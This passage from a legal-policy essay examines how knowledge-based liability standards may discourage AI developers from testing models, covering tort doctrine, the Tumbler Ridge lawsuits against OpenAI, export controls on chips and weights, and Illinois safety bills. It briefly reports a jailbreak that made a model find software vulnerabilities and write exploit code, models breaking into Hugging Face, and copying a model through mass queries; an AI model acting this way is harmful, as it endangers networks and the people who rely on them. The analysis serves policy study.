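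A jury could find against the developer that cancelled its test, on the ground that an expert would have finished it. The developer with weak methods would have to explain why it left the safeguards on. The developer that never thought of the risk is in the worst position, since any expert in AI now knows that capable models can help with cyberattacks. Only the developer with the careful lawyers is unaffected, because it already had the knowledge.

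*Borel* was about a failure to warn the people who handled the product, and a warning would not have stopped the hospital's attacker. In a misuse case, constructive knowledge mainly helps show that the release was negligent or the design defective. It does not satisfy a criminal statute that requires knowledge, and it rarely justifies punitive damages.

### What would a reasonable test have found?

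Medical researchers already knew how to X-ray a worker's lungs when Borel was handling asbestos. There is much less agreement about how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Results can depend on the tools the model has, whether testers have disabled its refusals, and how many attempts they allow. A court therefore has to decide what tests a reasonable developer would have run at the time of release, and then what those tests would have shown.

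If the developer kept a copy of the model, an expert witness could test it with the methods available at that date. The expert's answer will often be a probability. Suppose each attempt has an independent 20% chance of revealing the capability. Three attempts would have a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of revealing it, and four would have a 59% chance. A civil plaintiff needs more than 50%, so the patients could lose if reasonable care required three attempts and win if it required four. No current standard is precise enough to settle how many attempts were required. The relaxed rules on causation in cases like *Zuchowicz* would help the patients.

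It is also unclear whether a developer must use the best methods known to researchers or only those that practitioners use. On Choi's account of negligence, nobody has to apply research that practitioners have not yet adopted. *Borel*, however, holds manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert, who would have read that research. The difference matters because a better way of drawing out a model's abilities may appear a few months before a release.

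Jurors will also know that the attack happened. In an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski published in 1995, some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Other participants saw the same evidence but were told that a flood had occurred, and most thought the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. Judges can exclude unreliable expert evidence, partly by asking whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong, but this doesn't stop jurors from thinking the danger was obvious.

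Finding the experts may also be a problem. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the independent organizations that test models, and still make up much of their staff. Some may own shares in their old employers, and the organizations depend on the developers for access. To avoid part of the dispute, he suggests that legislatures consider requiring a developer that wrongfully caused a catastrophe to pay additional damages if it had not used a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used, and if the omission was plausibly a cause. A court could then compare the developer with its competitors instead of imagining an ideal test. One unusually cautious company could set the standard for the others, although the rule would not help if every company tested badly.

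Ramakrishnan also suggests extra damages for developers that are found liable for an injury and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose it. This would make it more expensive for a developer not to know about an injury than to know. But he doubts that any such change could fully remove the incentive not to look.

### Do knowledge rules really make people look away?

Patent law is the best real-world comparison. A company that directly infringes a patent owes ordinary damages even if it had never heard of the patent. A court can triple those damages if the infringement was willful, which usually requires knowledge. In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission reported that some companies told it they avoided reading competitors' patents for fear of triple damages. Mark Lemley and Ragesh Tangri wrote the same year that company lawyers regularly advised clients not to read patents if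 they could avoid it.

This advice undermines one purpose of patents, which is to tell other engineers how inventions work. The practice is good evidence that a penalty for knowledge can discourage people from looking even when ignorance is no defense to the main claim. Punitive damages could have the same effect on AI developers. But engineers also ignore patents because there are so many and they are tedious to read, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from the law.

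The doctrine of willful blindness has only partly corrected this. In *Motiva Patents v. HTC* (2019), a federal judge in Texas let a patent owner argue that a policy of never reading other people's patents was itself willful blindness. Other judges have required a link between the policy and the particular patent. Judges would probably disagree in the same way about an AI company with a general policy against testing for dangerous capabilities.

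In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about the company's virtual-reality products. They said that after a whistleblower leaked internal studies in 2021, Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked sensitive research on users. Staff could reportedly reduce the risk of such research by involving lawyers, so that the work might be privileged, or by describing their findings more vaguely. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual-reality division since 2022.

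In a court filing made public in November 2025, school districts suing Meta said the company had studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week in 2020. They said Meta called off further work after participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta answered that it had stopped because the method was flawed. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain documents in which its lawyers appeared to advise researchers to limit or remove findings about harm to teenagers. Meta said these were ordinary legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings.

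These are mostly one side's allegations. The reported change in policy followed a leak, so fear of publicity could explain the conduct as well as fear of liability could. But the allegations show how hard it is to tell avoidance from ordinary management, since companies often stop flawed studies.

An experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) isolated the choice to stay ignorant. Participants chose between option A, which paid them $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which paid each person $5. When participants could see all the payments, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, they saw only their own payments, and there was an even chance that the stranger's payments were reversed, which made option A better for both people. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% did not. Of the 16 participants for whom the stranger's payments had not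 been reversed, only six (38%) chose the equal split.

That experiment was small, but the result has held up. In a meta-analysis of similar studies, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) found that 40% avoided information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic behavior was 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

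No participant faced a lawsuit, and the sums were trivial compared with the cost of delaying a model. People seem to avoid information partly to preserve a good opinion of themselves, and they would do so under any legal rule. A rule that excuses ignorance would add a financial reason. When Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber (2014) let third parties punish people who had made such choices, the third parties punished the willfully ignorant less than those who had knowingly produced an unfair result. Jurors might be similarly lenient toward a developer that cancelled its test, even when the judge tells them that willful blindness counts as knowledge.

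### When looking creates the liability

Developers of hosted models also monitor how customers use them, and the law can penalize a company for monitoring. The best-known example is *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). Prodigy, which ran online message boards, advertised itself as suitable for families, used software to screen out offensive language, and appointed people to enforce its rules. When an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, a New York court held that Prodigy had chosen to control content and was therefore a publisher, which could be liable for the post as a newspaper would be. Four years earlier, a federal court had ruled for CompuServe, which did not review what appeared in the forum at issue, so the safest policy was apparently not to moderate at all.

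Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating online services as the publishers of information that someone else provides, and protects the services' good-faith efforts to remove objectionable material. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an appeals court extended the protection to a service that had received complaints about a post. It reasoned that if notice created liability, any effort to screen posts would give a service more notice and therefore more liability.

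Section 230 removed the penalty for reviewing user content by protecting companies whether or not they review it. It probably gives AI developers little protection, since a model's answers are not simply information that someone else provided. Courts have decided little on this so far.

### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that an automated system at OpenAI flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months before the attack. They say a safety team reviewed the account and recommended telling the police, but the company's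 leaders overruled the team and closed the account, after which she opened another.

OpenAI admits that it closed the first account in June 2025 without notifying the police, and says it had concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for a report. It disputes parts of the plaintiffs' version of events, including the claim that its head of global affairs made the decision. Chief executive Sam Altman has apologized to the town for failing to report the account.

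By November, OpenAI faced 41 suits in federal court in California from victims' families, survivors, the school district and the province (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs say that two of the employees who reviewed the account believed there was a credible threat of serious physical harm. That is far more specific than the general knowledge alleged in *Taamneh*, where the plaintiffs lost. The suits also allege negligence (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). For that claim, the plaintiffs do not have to prove that OpenAI wanted to help the shooter.

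The plaintiffs must prove that OpenAI owed them a duty. American law does not generally require people to warn the police about someone else's planned crime. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California rule that therapists must protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it does books and video games.

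The therapist rule comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The court imposed a duty on therapists who recognize that a patient is dangerous and on those who have constructive knowledge of the danger, meaning they should have recognized it by the standards of their profession. In 1985 California's legislature limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against an identifiable victim.

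The same choice matters for AI companies. If OpenAI were liable only because its reviewers recognized the danger, a competitor that never scanned conversations would be safe from the same claim. If the duty also covered what a reasonable company would have detected, not scanning would not protect the competitor. But the competitor would then have to read many private conversations, and might report many people who were writing fiction or venting anger. The choice also affects the claim over the second account. The ban does not prove that OpenAI knew she had returned, so the plaintiffs may have to argue that it should have found out.

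OpenAI has also argued that the cases should be heard in British Columbia. The individual plaintiffs responded that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that under the province's wrongful-death rules some families could recover little more than funeral costs. In early December a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the shooter's conversations sealed and ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

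The suits do not seem to have made OpenAI monitor less. It has promised to improve its detection of banned users who return and its procedures for referring threats to the police. After eight deaths, public pressure may outweigh the legal advantage of knowing less. A smaller company that has never had such a case and has not yet built a monitoring system may decide not to build one.

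## How do export controls combine technical thresholds with knowledge?

American export law applies both kinds of standard to the same sale. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, cover goods, software and technology with civilian and military uses. A company needs a license to export some items because of what the items can do, and needs one for other items only if it knows that the buyer intends a prohibited use. BIS has long dealt with sellers who avoid learning much about their customers, and since 2025 it has tried to fit AI models into its rules.

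### One valve, two triggers

The Commerce Control List describes items mainly by their technical properties. One entry, cited in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, covers valves that are at least 5 millimeters in size, have a bellows seal, and are made of or lined with aluminum, nickel or certain alloys. Such valves are useful for enriching uranium.

The catch-all controls in part 744 of the EAR cover items not on the list. An older copy of the rule on nuclear uses, in Chan Robles' *Commerce and Foreign Trade*, requires a license for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows the item will be used, directly or indirectly, in certain nuclear activities. The rule exempts exports to some friendly countries.

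Suppose an American manufacturer sells valves to a dairy in a country to which exporting listed valves requires a license. A 6-millimeter valve is on the list, so the manufacturer needs a license even if the dairy will only pump milk through it. A 4-millimeter valve is too small for that entry, so if no other entry covers it, the manufacturer needs a license only if it knows that the dairy is buying for an enrichment plant.

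| Valve | What the manufacturer knows | License needed? | If it ships without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm | It measured wrongly and thinks the valve is 4 mm | Yes | Civil penalty possible, but no crime |
| 4 mm | Nothing suspicious | No | No violation |
| 4 mm | It saw strong signs of an enrichment plant and asked no questions | Yes, if it was aware of a high probability | Civil penalty possible, and a crime if it acted willfully |
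| 4 mm | BIS has told it in writing that sales to this buyer need a license | Yes | Civil penalty possible, and probably a crime |

Section 4819 of Title 50 of the United States Code sets the penalties. A civil penalty can reach the greater of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, and BIS can also bar the company from exporting. The government does not have to prove fault to impose a civil penalty. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court accepted that the Commerce Department could penalize an exporter under an earlier statute without showing that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules. Criminal penalties can reach $1 million and 20 years in prison, but they apply only to willful violations, which generally means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

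Strict liability, or civil liability without fault, matters most for listed items. For unlisted items, knowledge is part of what creates the license requirement under the catch-all rule, so a manufacturer that knows nothing about the enrichment plant has not broken the rule.

### Knowledge that includes a strong suspicion

Under the EAR's definition, a person knows of a circumstance if they are certain of it or aware of a high probability that it exists or will occur. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the person consciously disregarded known facts, or from "willful avoidance of facts." The wording has been in the regulations since 1996, according to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, and matches a standard American law applies to companies that pay bribes through agents.

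Knowledge under the EAR is easier to prove than willful blindness under *Global-Tech*, because deliberate steps to avoid the truth are only one kind of evidence of awareness. Unlike the Model Penal Code's rule, the EAR definition also covers future events, which matters for suppliers because customers use a product after it is supplied.

The definition still depends on what someone believed. It treats "reason to know" as a form of knowledge and defines knowledge by awareness, even though the phrase sounds like negligence. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard and replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not," but the text in force in August 2026 keeps the old wording. A supplier that thinks there is a 30% chance of a prohibited use therefore probably doesn't know of one under this definition.

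*BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains how companies should behave under the knowledge standard. They should look for red flags, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers or a customer declining installation that is included in the price. A company that sees a red flag has a duty to investigate. If it cannot resolve the concern, it should abandon the sale or take the matter to BIS. A company that sees no red flags may normally rely on what the customer has said.

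The guidance also includes the instruction "Do not self-blind," which means, for instance, that a company should not have its sales staff ask customers to keep quiet about what the product is for. A policy of avoiding bad news does not protect the company and usually counts against it when BIS decides on a penalty. BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, and failing to pass warnings to responsible senior officials may itself be self-blinding. A similar rule for AI could count against a developer whose lawyers keep alarming test results from the executives who approve releases.

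But these rules concern only information that would reach the company in the normal course of business. A developer that never thought of the risk and received no warning about a customer would have nothing to investigate. Export Law Blog also observes that the regulations do not specify when a company knows something. It describes a case in which BIS charged Amplifier Research, as a separate count, with acting with knowledge of illegal exports.

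### When the government supplies the knowledge

BIS can avoid an argument about what an exporter believed by sending it an "is informed" letter, a private notice that certain exports now require a license. Just Security reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China. In August 2022, for example, Nvidia received one covering its A100 and H100 chips.

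The letter does not accuse the company of anything and applies only to later transactions. It suits cases where intelligence agencies know something about a buyer that the seller could not have found out. A company that receives one has no reason to avoid learning more, since its ignorance no longer affects whether it needs a license. But BIS can send a letter without public notice or comment, so other companies may not learn what standard BIS applied.

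### From what the designer wanted to what the item does

Many entries on the control list cover items "specially designed" for some purpose. Until 2013 the EAR had no general definition of the phrase, and exporters often had to work out what a designer had intended, perhaps decades earlier. Two identical bolts could have different legal statuses because one engineer designed his for a fighter jet and another designed his for an airliner.

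Under the definition BIS adopted in 2013, an item is provisionally "specially designed" if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function described in the list, or if it is a part, accessory or piece of software for use with a listed item. The definition then excludes many ordinary parts, including bolts and other fasteners of any shape, and any part with the same function, performance and form as one already in production for an uncontrolled product.

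The notes to the definition give the example of a garage door opener. Someone could use its electrical signal to set off a bomb, but the opener lacks the range and advanced encoding that detonating equipment usually needs, so it is not specially designed for detonating explosives. A device with those properties could meet the definition regardless of what its maker called it.

The reform kept a role for knowledge. A part or piece of software also escapes if its maker developed it as a general-purpose product, with no knowledge that it was for use with a particular item or type of item. The maker can use this release only if it proves this with documents written during development, such as design concepts, marketing plans or contracts.

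That rule reverses the usual problem with records, because an exporter that writes down nothing loses a way out of the control.

The definition could matter for AI because the list includes software specially designed or modified to generate "intrusion software," meaning programs that evade security tools and then extract data or run outside commands. A general-purpose model that can write such a program resembles the garage door opener, at least if the ability comes from general coding skill. A version that a company has trained further on exploits and sells for breaking into networks is much more like the detonating equipment. There is a large gray area between them, especially as general coding skill improves. Unlike improvements to a garage door opener, which don't make it a better detonator, improvements in general coding skill can make a model better at writing intrusion software.

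### Model weights on the list, and off it again

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export-control list entry, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of advanced AI models. According to Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the entry covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. Exporting the weights to any country would have required a license unless an exception applied. BIS would have presumed approval for 18 listed destinations, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and denial for the rest.

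This was an effects-based control that depended on a property of the model. Developers can count training operations without running capability evaluations, so the threshold was easy to apply but gave them no reason to test.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which instead bases license requirements on what a person knows. The statement covers the training of AI models for companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A person may need a license to supply advanced chips to a cloud provider for such training, or to transfer chips already abroad for it, if they know that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.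 Americans who know this may also need a license to help with the training, even if they export nothing.

That is hard to know about a general-purpose model. A Chinese company may train one to answer customers' questions, and an intelligence agency may adopt it a year later. The cloud provider could suspect this from the start without thinking it highly probable. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes the policy as potentially broader than the control on weights, because it puts cloud providers on notice that customers from these countries may be training models for prohibited uses. BIS might then attribute knowledge to a provider that keeps serving such customers. The provider could reasonably respond that a public warning about a whole group of countries is weaker evidence than a letter naming one customer.

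The control on weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and added a control on overseas computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms the removal of entry 4E091, which no other entry has replaced.

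The new rule, Section 744.24, combines a technical threshold with a knowledge requirement. A company needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center providing more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips) to companies headquartered in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries, or to their subsidiaries. This metric accounts for both a chip's speed and the size of the numbers it handles. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among linked data centers, and an operator that starts serving such customers later needs its own license. The rule exempts recommendation systems like those that online shops and social media companies use.

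The new rule requires the exporter to know only who the customers are and how much computing they will get, whereas the May 2025 guidance depended on whether anyone knew about a military purpose. Companies can check those facts, and BIS now expects them to investigate their customers' ownership. As it did with "specially designed," BIS has shifted from purposes toward facts that outsiders can verify. The rule is in force, with public comments due by January 19, 2027, but it controls chips and barely addresses finished models.

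### The letter that switched off two models

BIS had already tried to control finished models by letter. On June 12, 2026, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

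The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce the results. S&P Global reports that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told lawmakers the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model, not on a phone call.

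The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about items that might be diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for invoking the military intelligence rule, but knows of no precedent for using it to require a license for every foreign person, whatever the country or use.

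It was also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might control:

- **The weights.** They fit the regulations best, but users of a hosted model never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, including some who could fix the safeguards.
- **The outputs.** The EAR's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop or use certain items, so instructions for building a controlled cyberweapon might qualify.
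- **Access to the running model.** This is what the letter restricted, and the government has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export.

BIS had taken that traditional view in several advisory opinions since 2009. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the November rule materially narrows that view but does not overturn it. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked it.

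Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply, that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this with software that a company distributes only in machine-readable form. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct the source code, but giving the machine-readable form to a foreigner in the United States is not an export under the EAR. The comparison is good for access inside the country but less useful for users abroad, because sending them the machine-readable form is an export.

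A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Three days later, Commerce let approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On June 30 it withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, and had promised to cooperate with the government on future releases. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement. The withdrawal may have ended the lawsuit before any court could decide whether access is an export.

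The letter was formally about foreign users, but it worked like a ban based on the model's capabilities. Its effect on testing is mixed. Anthropic got its models back partly by building a better safeguard and letting a government center test it, which rewards careful work. However, the control applied to a model whose weakness another company had found and reported, while similar models that nobody had singled out stayed available. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether the department had judged every model by the same standard and whether open-weight models had the same capability. If the department applied different standards and open-weight models had the same capability, companies have a reason not to report jailbreaks.

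### Weights that anyone can download

The EAR generally do not cover "published" software or technology, which is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Section 734.7 lists posting on a public website as one way to publish. For this reason, the January 2025 control applied only to closed weights. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The ordinary catch-all controls have the same limit because they apply only to items subject to the EAR.

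The result is odd if the goal is to keep a capability away from foreign armies. If the 2025 rule had taken effect, a developer would have needed a license to send closed weights to one laboratory in Brazil, which BIS would have presumptively denied, but could have posted the same weights online for everyone, including that laboratory, without a license.

There are good reasons for the exemption. Scientists and programmers rely on being able to publish, and BIS cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Requiring a license to publish would also raise First Amendment questions. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

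A developer that publishes a model's weights still cannot legally help every user. The EAR separately restrict Americans' support for weapons programs and foreign military intelligence, even when the item involved is outside the regulations. An American engineer who knowingly adapts a published model for a Chinese military-intelligence unit could therefore break the law, even though downloading the model did not. If the developer's license limits who may pass the weights on, it is less certain that the weights have been published in the legal sense.

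### Europe's catch-all and the chemical weapons treaty

Article 4 of the European Union's Regulation 2021/821 is a catch-all for items that are not on the EU's list. It covers items that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported military goods. The exporter's duties depend on how it came to know:

- If the national authority has informed the exporter of such a use, the exporter needs an authorization.
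- If the exporter is itself aware of such an intended use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require an authorization.
- If the exporter only has grounds for suspicion, a member state may require an authorization under its own law.

An American exporter needs a license as soon as it knows of a prohibited use, while a European exporter must report the use to the authority and wait for a decision. Reporting tells the authority about the buyer and means the exporter does not have to judge the danger alone. A further rule, which applies only in countries that have adopted it, covers suppliers who suspect a prohibited use but do not think it highly probable.

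Article 5 has a similar rule for surveillance tools that governments may use for repression. The exporter must notify the authority if it is aware of the intended use "according to its due diligence findings." The phrase assumes that the exporter has investigated, so it fits less well when the exporter has no findings because it never looked.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies even more on purpose. Almost any poison has a peaceful use, so the treaty defines toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and their "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes." Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The treaty's lists of chemicals determine what countries must declare and open to inspection, not what counts as a weapon.

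Chlorine shows why the drafters did this. It is on none of the lists because cities need it to purify water. In 2018 a Syrian military helicopter dropped chlorine on Douma and killed 43 people, according to investigators from the organization that enforces the treaty. The criterion made that chlorine a chemical weapon without restricting the chemical's use in water treatment.

A similar definition for AI would stay up to date as models changed, because it would not depend on a computing threshold. It would also blame the right person for misuse, since a general-purpose model would be lawful for its developer to hold and would become a weapon only when someone else used it to attack the hospital. But the attacker is already guilty of a crime, and the definition would not cover the developer, whose purposes are nearly always commercial.

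The words about types and quantities are harder to apply to AI models. They let an inspector infer purpose from physical facts, such as a stock of 50 tons of chlorine, which is more than a swimming pool needs. No quantity of model weights is suspicious in this way, because one copy is enough for either a researcher or an extortionist. The nearest equivalents are how much computing a customer uses and the pattern of its requests, which only the operator of a hosted model can see.

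### When the developer cannot tell who is asking

Listing transfers to models better than any other part of export law. Suppose a list entry covered models able to take over a hospital's network without human help. Civil penalties do not require fault, so developer C, which never tested its model, would risk a penalty each time it exported the weights. It could reduce that risk only by testing. A capability entry would give developers a reason to test, which the 10²⁶ threshold did not. It would also be harder to administer, because two competent laboratories can test the same model and disagree about what it can do.

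The catch-all approach works reasonably well when a developer signs contracts with its customers, because it can ask who they are and refuse requests that don't fit their business, such as a bakery asking for help with missile guidance. It works badly for a chatbot with 100 million anonymous accounts. If one account in a million belongs to a foreign military-intelligence agency, the developer should expect about 100 such customers and can be almost certain that it has some. But the chance that any particular account is one of them is one in a million, which is far from a high probability, so a catch-all applied to individual transactions would not cover any of them. Courts take much the same view of general knowledge in secondary liability.

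An open release could lead to the opposite result, because the developer supplies everyone with a single decision and can be nearly certain that someone prohibited will use the weights. If Congress removed the exemption for published software and kept the definition of knowledge, the knowledge-based catch-all could cover almost any capable open-weight model, however good the developer's intentions. That would be close to a ban on publishing such models.

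Prompts to a hosted model may contain red flags. The developer receives these prompts in the normal course of business, so a policy of discarding them unread to avoid learning of red flags looks like self-blinding. Discarding them to protect users' privacy looks different, but the guidance does not say how to tell the two policies apart. Developers also have no general duty to scan for red flags that no employee has seen.

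The November 2026 rule suggests a partial answer, which is to check customers only above a threshold. A developer might have to verify the identity and ownership of anyone who buys a very large amount of access, as chip exporters must now do for data centers. That could catch a foreign laboratory trying to copy a model by asking it millions of questions. It would protect the hospital much less, because an attacker who needs only a few hundred good answers would stay far below the threshold. There would also be no export if the attacker were an American citizen working in the United States.

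## Can the law require testing or protect those who do it?

Legislators can order developers to test their models, make it more expensive not to test, or keep the results out of court. The right remedy depends on the standard, because an intent-based standard excuses a developer that never tests, while an effects-based one may only reward it for having no records. In 2026, the Illinois legislature considered three bills that took different approaches to testing.

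### A shield in exchange for a safety report

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February. The bill offered developers a safe harbor from liability for "critical harms" if they had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on the model at release.

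The bill defined a critical harm as one that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or with computing that cost more than $100 million.

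The bill therefore removed negligence and strict liability only for the largest harms. A careless developer whose model helped someone make a nerve agent would owe compensation if 99 people were hurt, but not if 100 were. The patients in the hospital attack would probably have kept their claims, because a person directed the attack and it presumably hurt fewer than 100 people.

OpenAI supported the bill, saying its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Gabriel Weil, who wants strict liability for frontier models, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting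 a very weak requirement.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the state of mind of a company engaged in highly dangerous activities typically does not matter. This rule applies to blasting but apparently not yet to AI models. Even compared with ordinary negligence, the bill was a large concession to developers. The Secure AI project, an advocacy group critical of the bill, said that 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to a Wired report excerpted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). The group's description of the poll question did not mention the bill's conditions, so opposition to this bill may be lower.

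SB 3444 gave developers some reason to test. Developer C, which never tested its model, would have struggled to write the required summary of its testing procedures and results. But the bill set no standard for the tests, so a developer that ran weak tests and found nothing would keep the shield, while one that tested thoroughly, found a danger and released the model anyway might be reckless and lose it.

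A developer could also have skipped the reports if it did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated. The word "reasonably" would have given courts some control over this exemption, but the developer would still have been able to avoid a test by predicting its result.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the safety requirements in the EU's code of practice, or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. In August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had made a similar request to California Governor Gavin Newsom, asking him to treat compliance with federal or international frameworks as a safe harbor from state rules. The newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, calls that request "regulatory arbitrage." The criticism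 seems too harsh for the federal option in SB 3444, since an agency with access to the model might find dangers that the developer had missed. However, the developer only had to sign the agreement, so the shield could apply before the agency finished its evaluation.

### The bill Anthropic backed, and the one that passed

Anthropic supported Illinois SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have prohibited large developers from using or releasing a frontier model if doing so posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk." The bill defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

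This prohibition resembled negligence, but the state could enforce it before anyone was hurt. The developer's actual knowledge did not matter, so a developer could not defend itself by saying it had never looked. Auditors would have reported each year on whether the developer followed its safety plan, whether parts of the plan were too vague to check, and whether its redactions were reasonable.

Munis reports that the bill would have made developers liable if their models killed or injured a child or caused severe emotional distress. The text as introduced did not give the child's family a right to sue. The attorney general could have fined a large chatbot provider up to $50,000 per violation, and a large frontier developer up to $1 million.

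Neither bill became law. SB 3444 was still in committee in the spring and does not appear to have advanced since (Illinois General Assembly, 2026, *Bill Status for SB 3444*). By May, Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* had cited Illinois as a sign that OpenAI's position had shifted. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a third bill, SB 315, before the legislature passed it that month (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). In August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a safety law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

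Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

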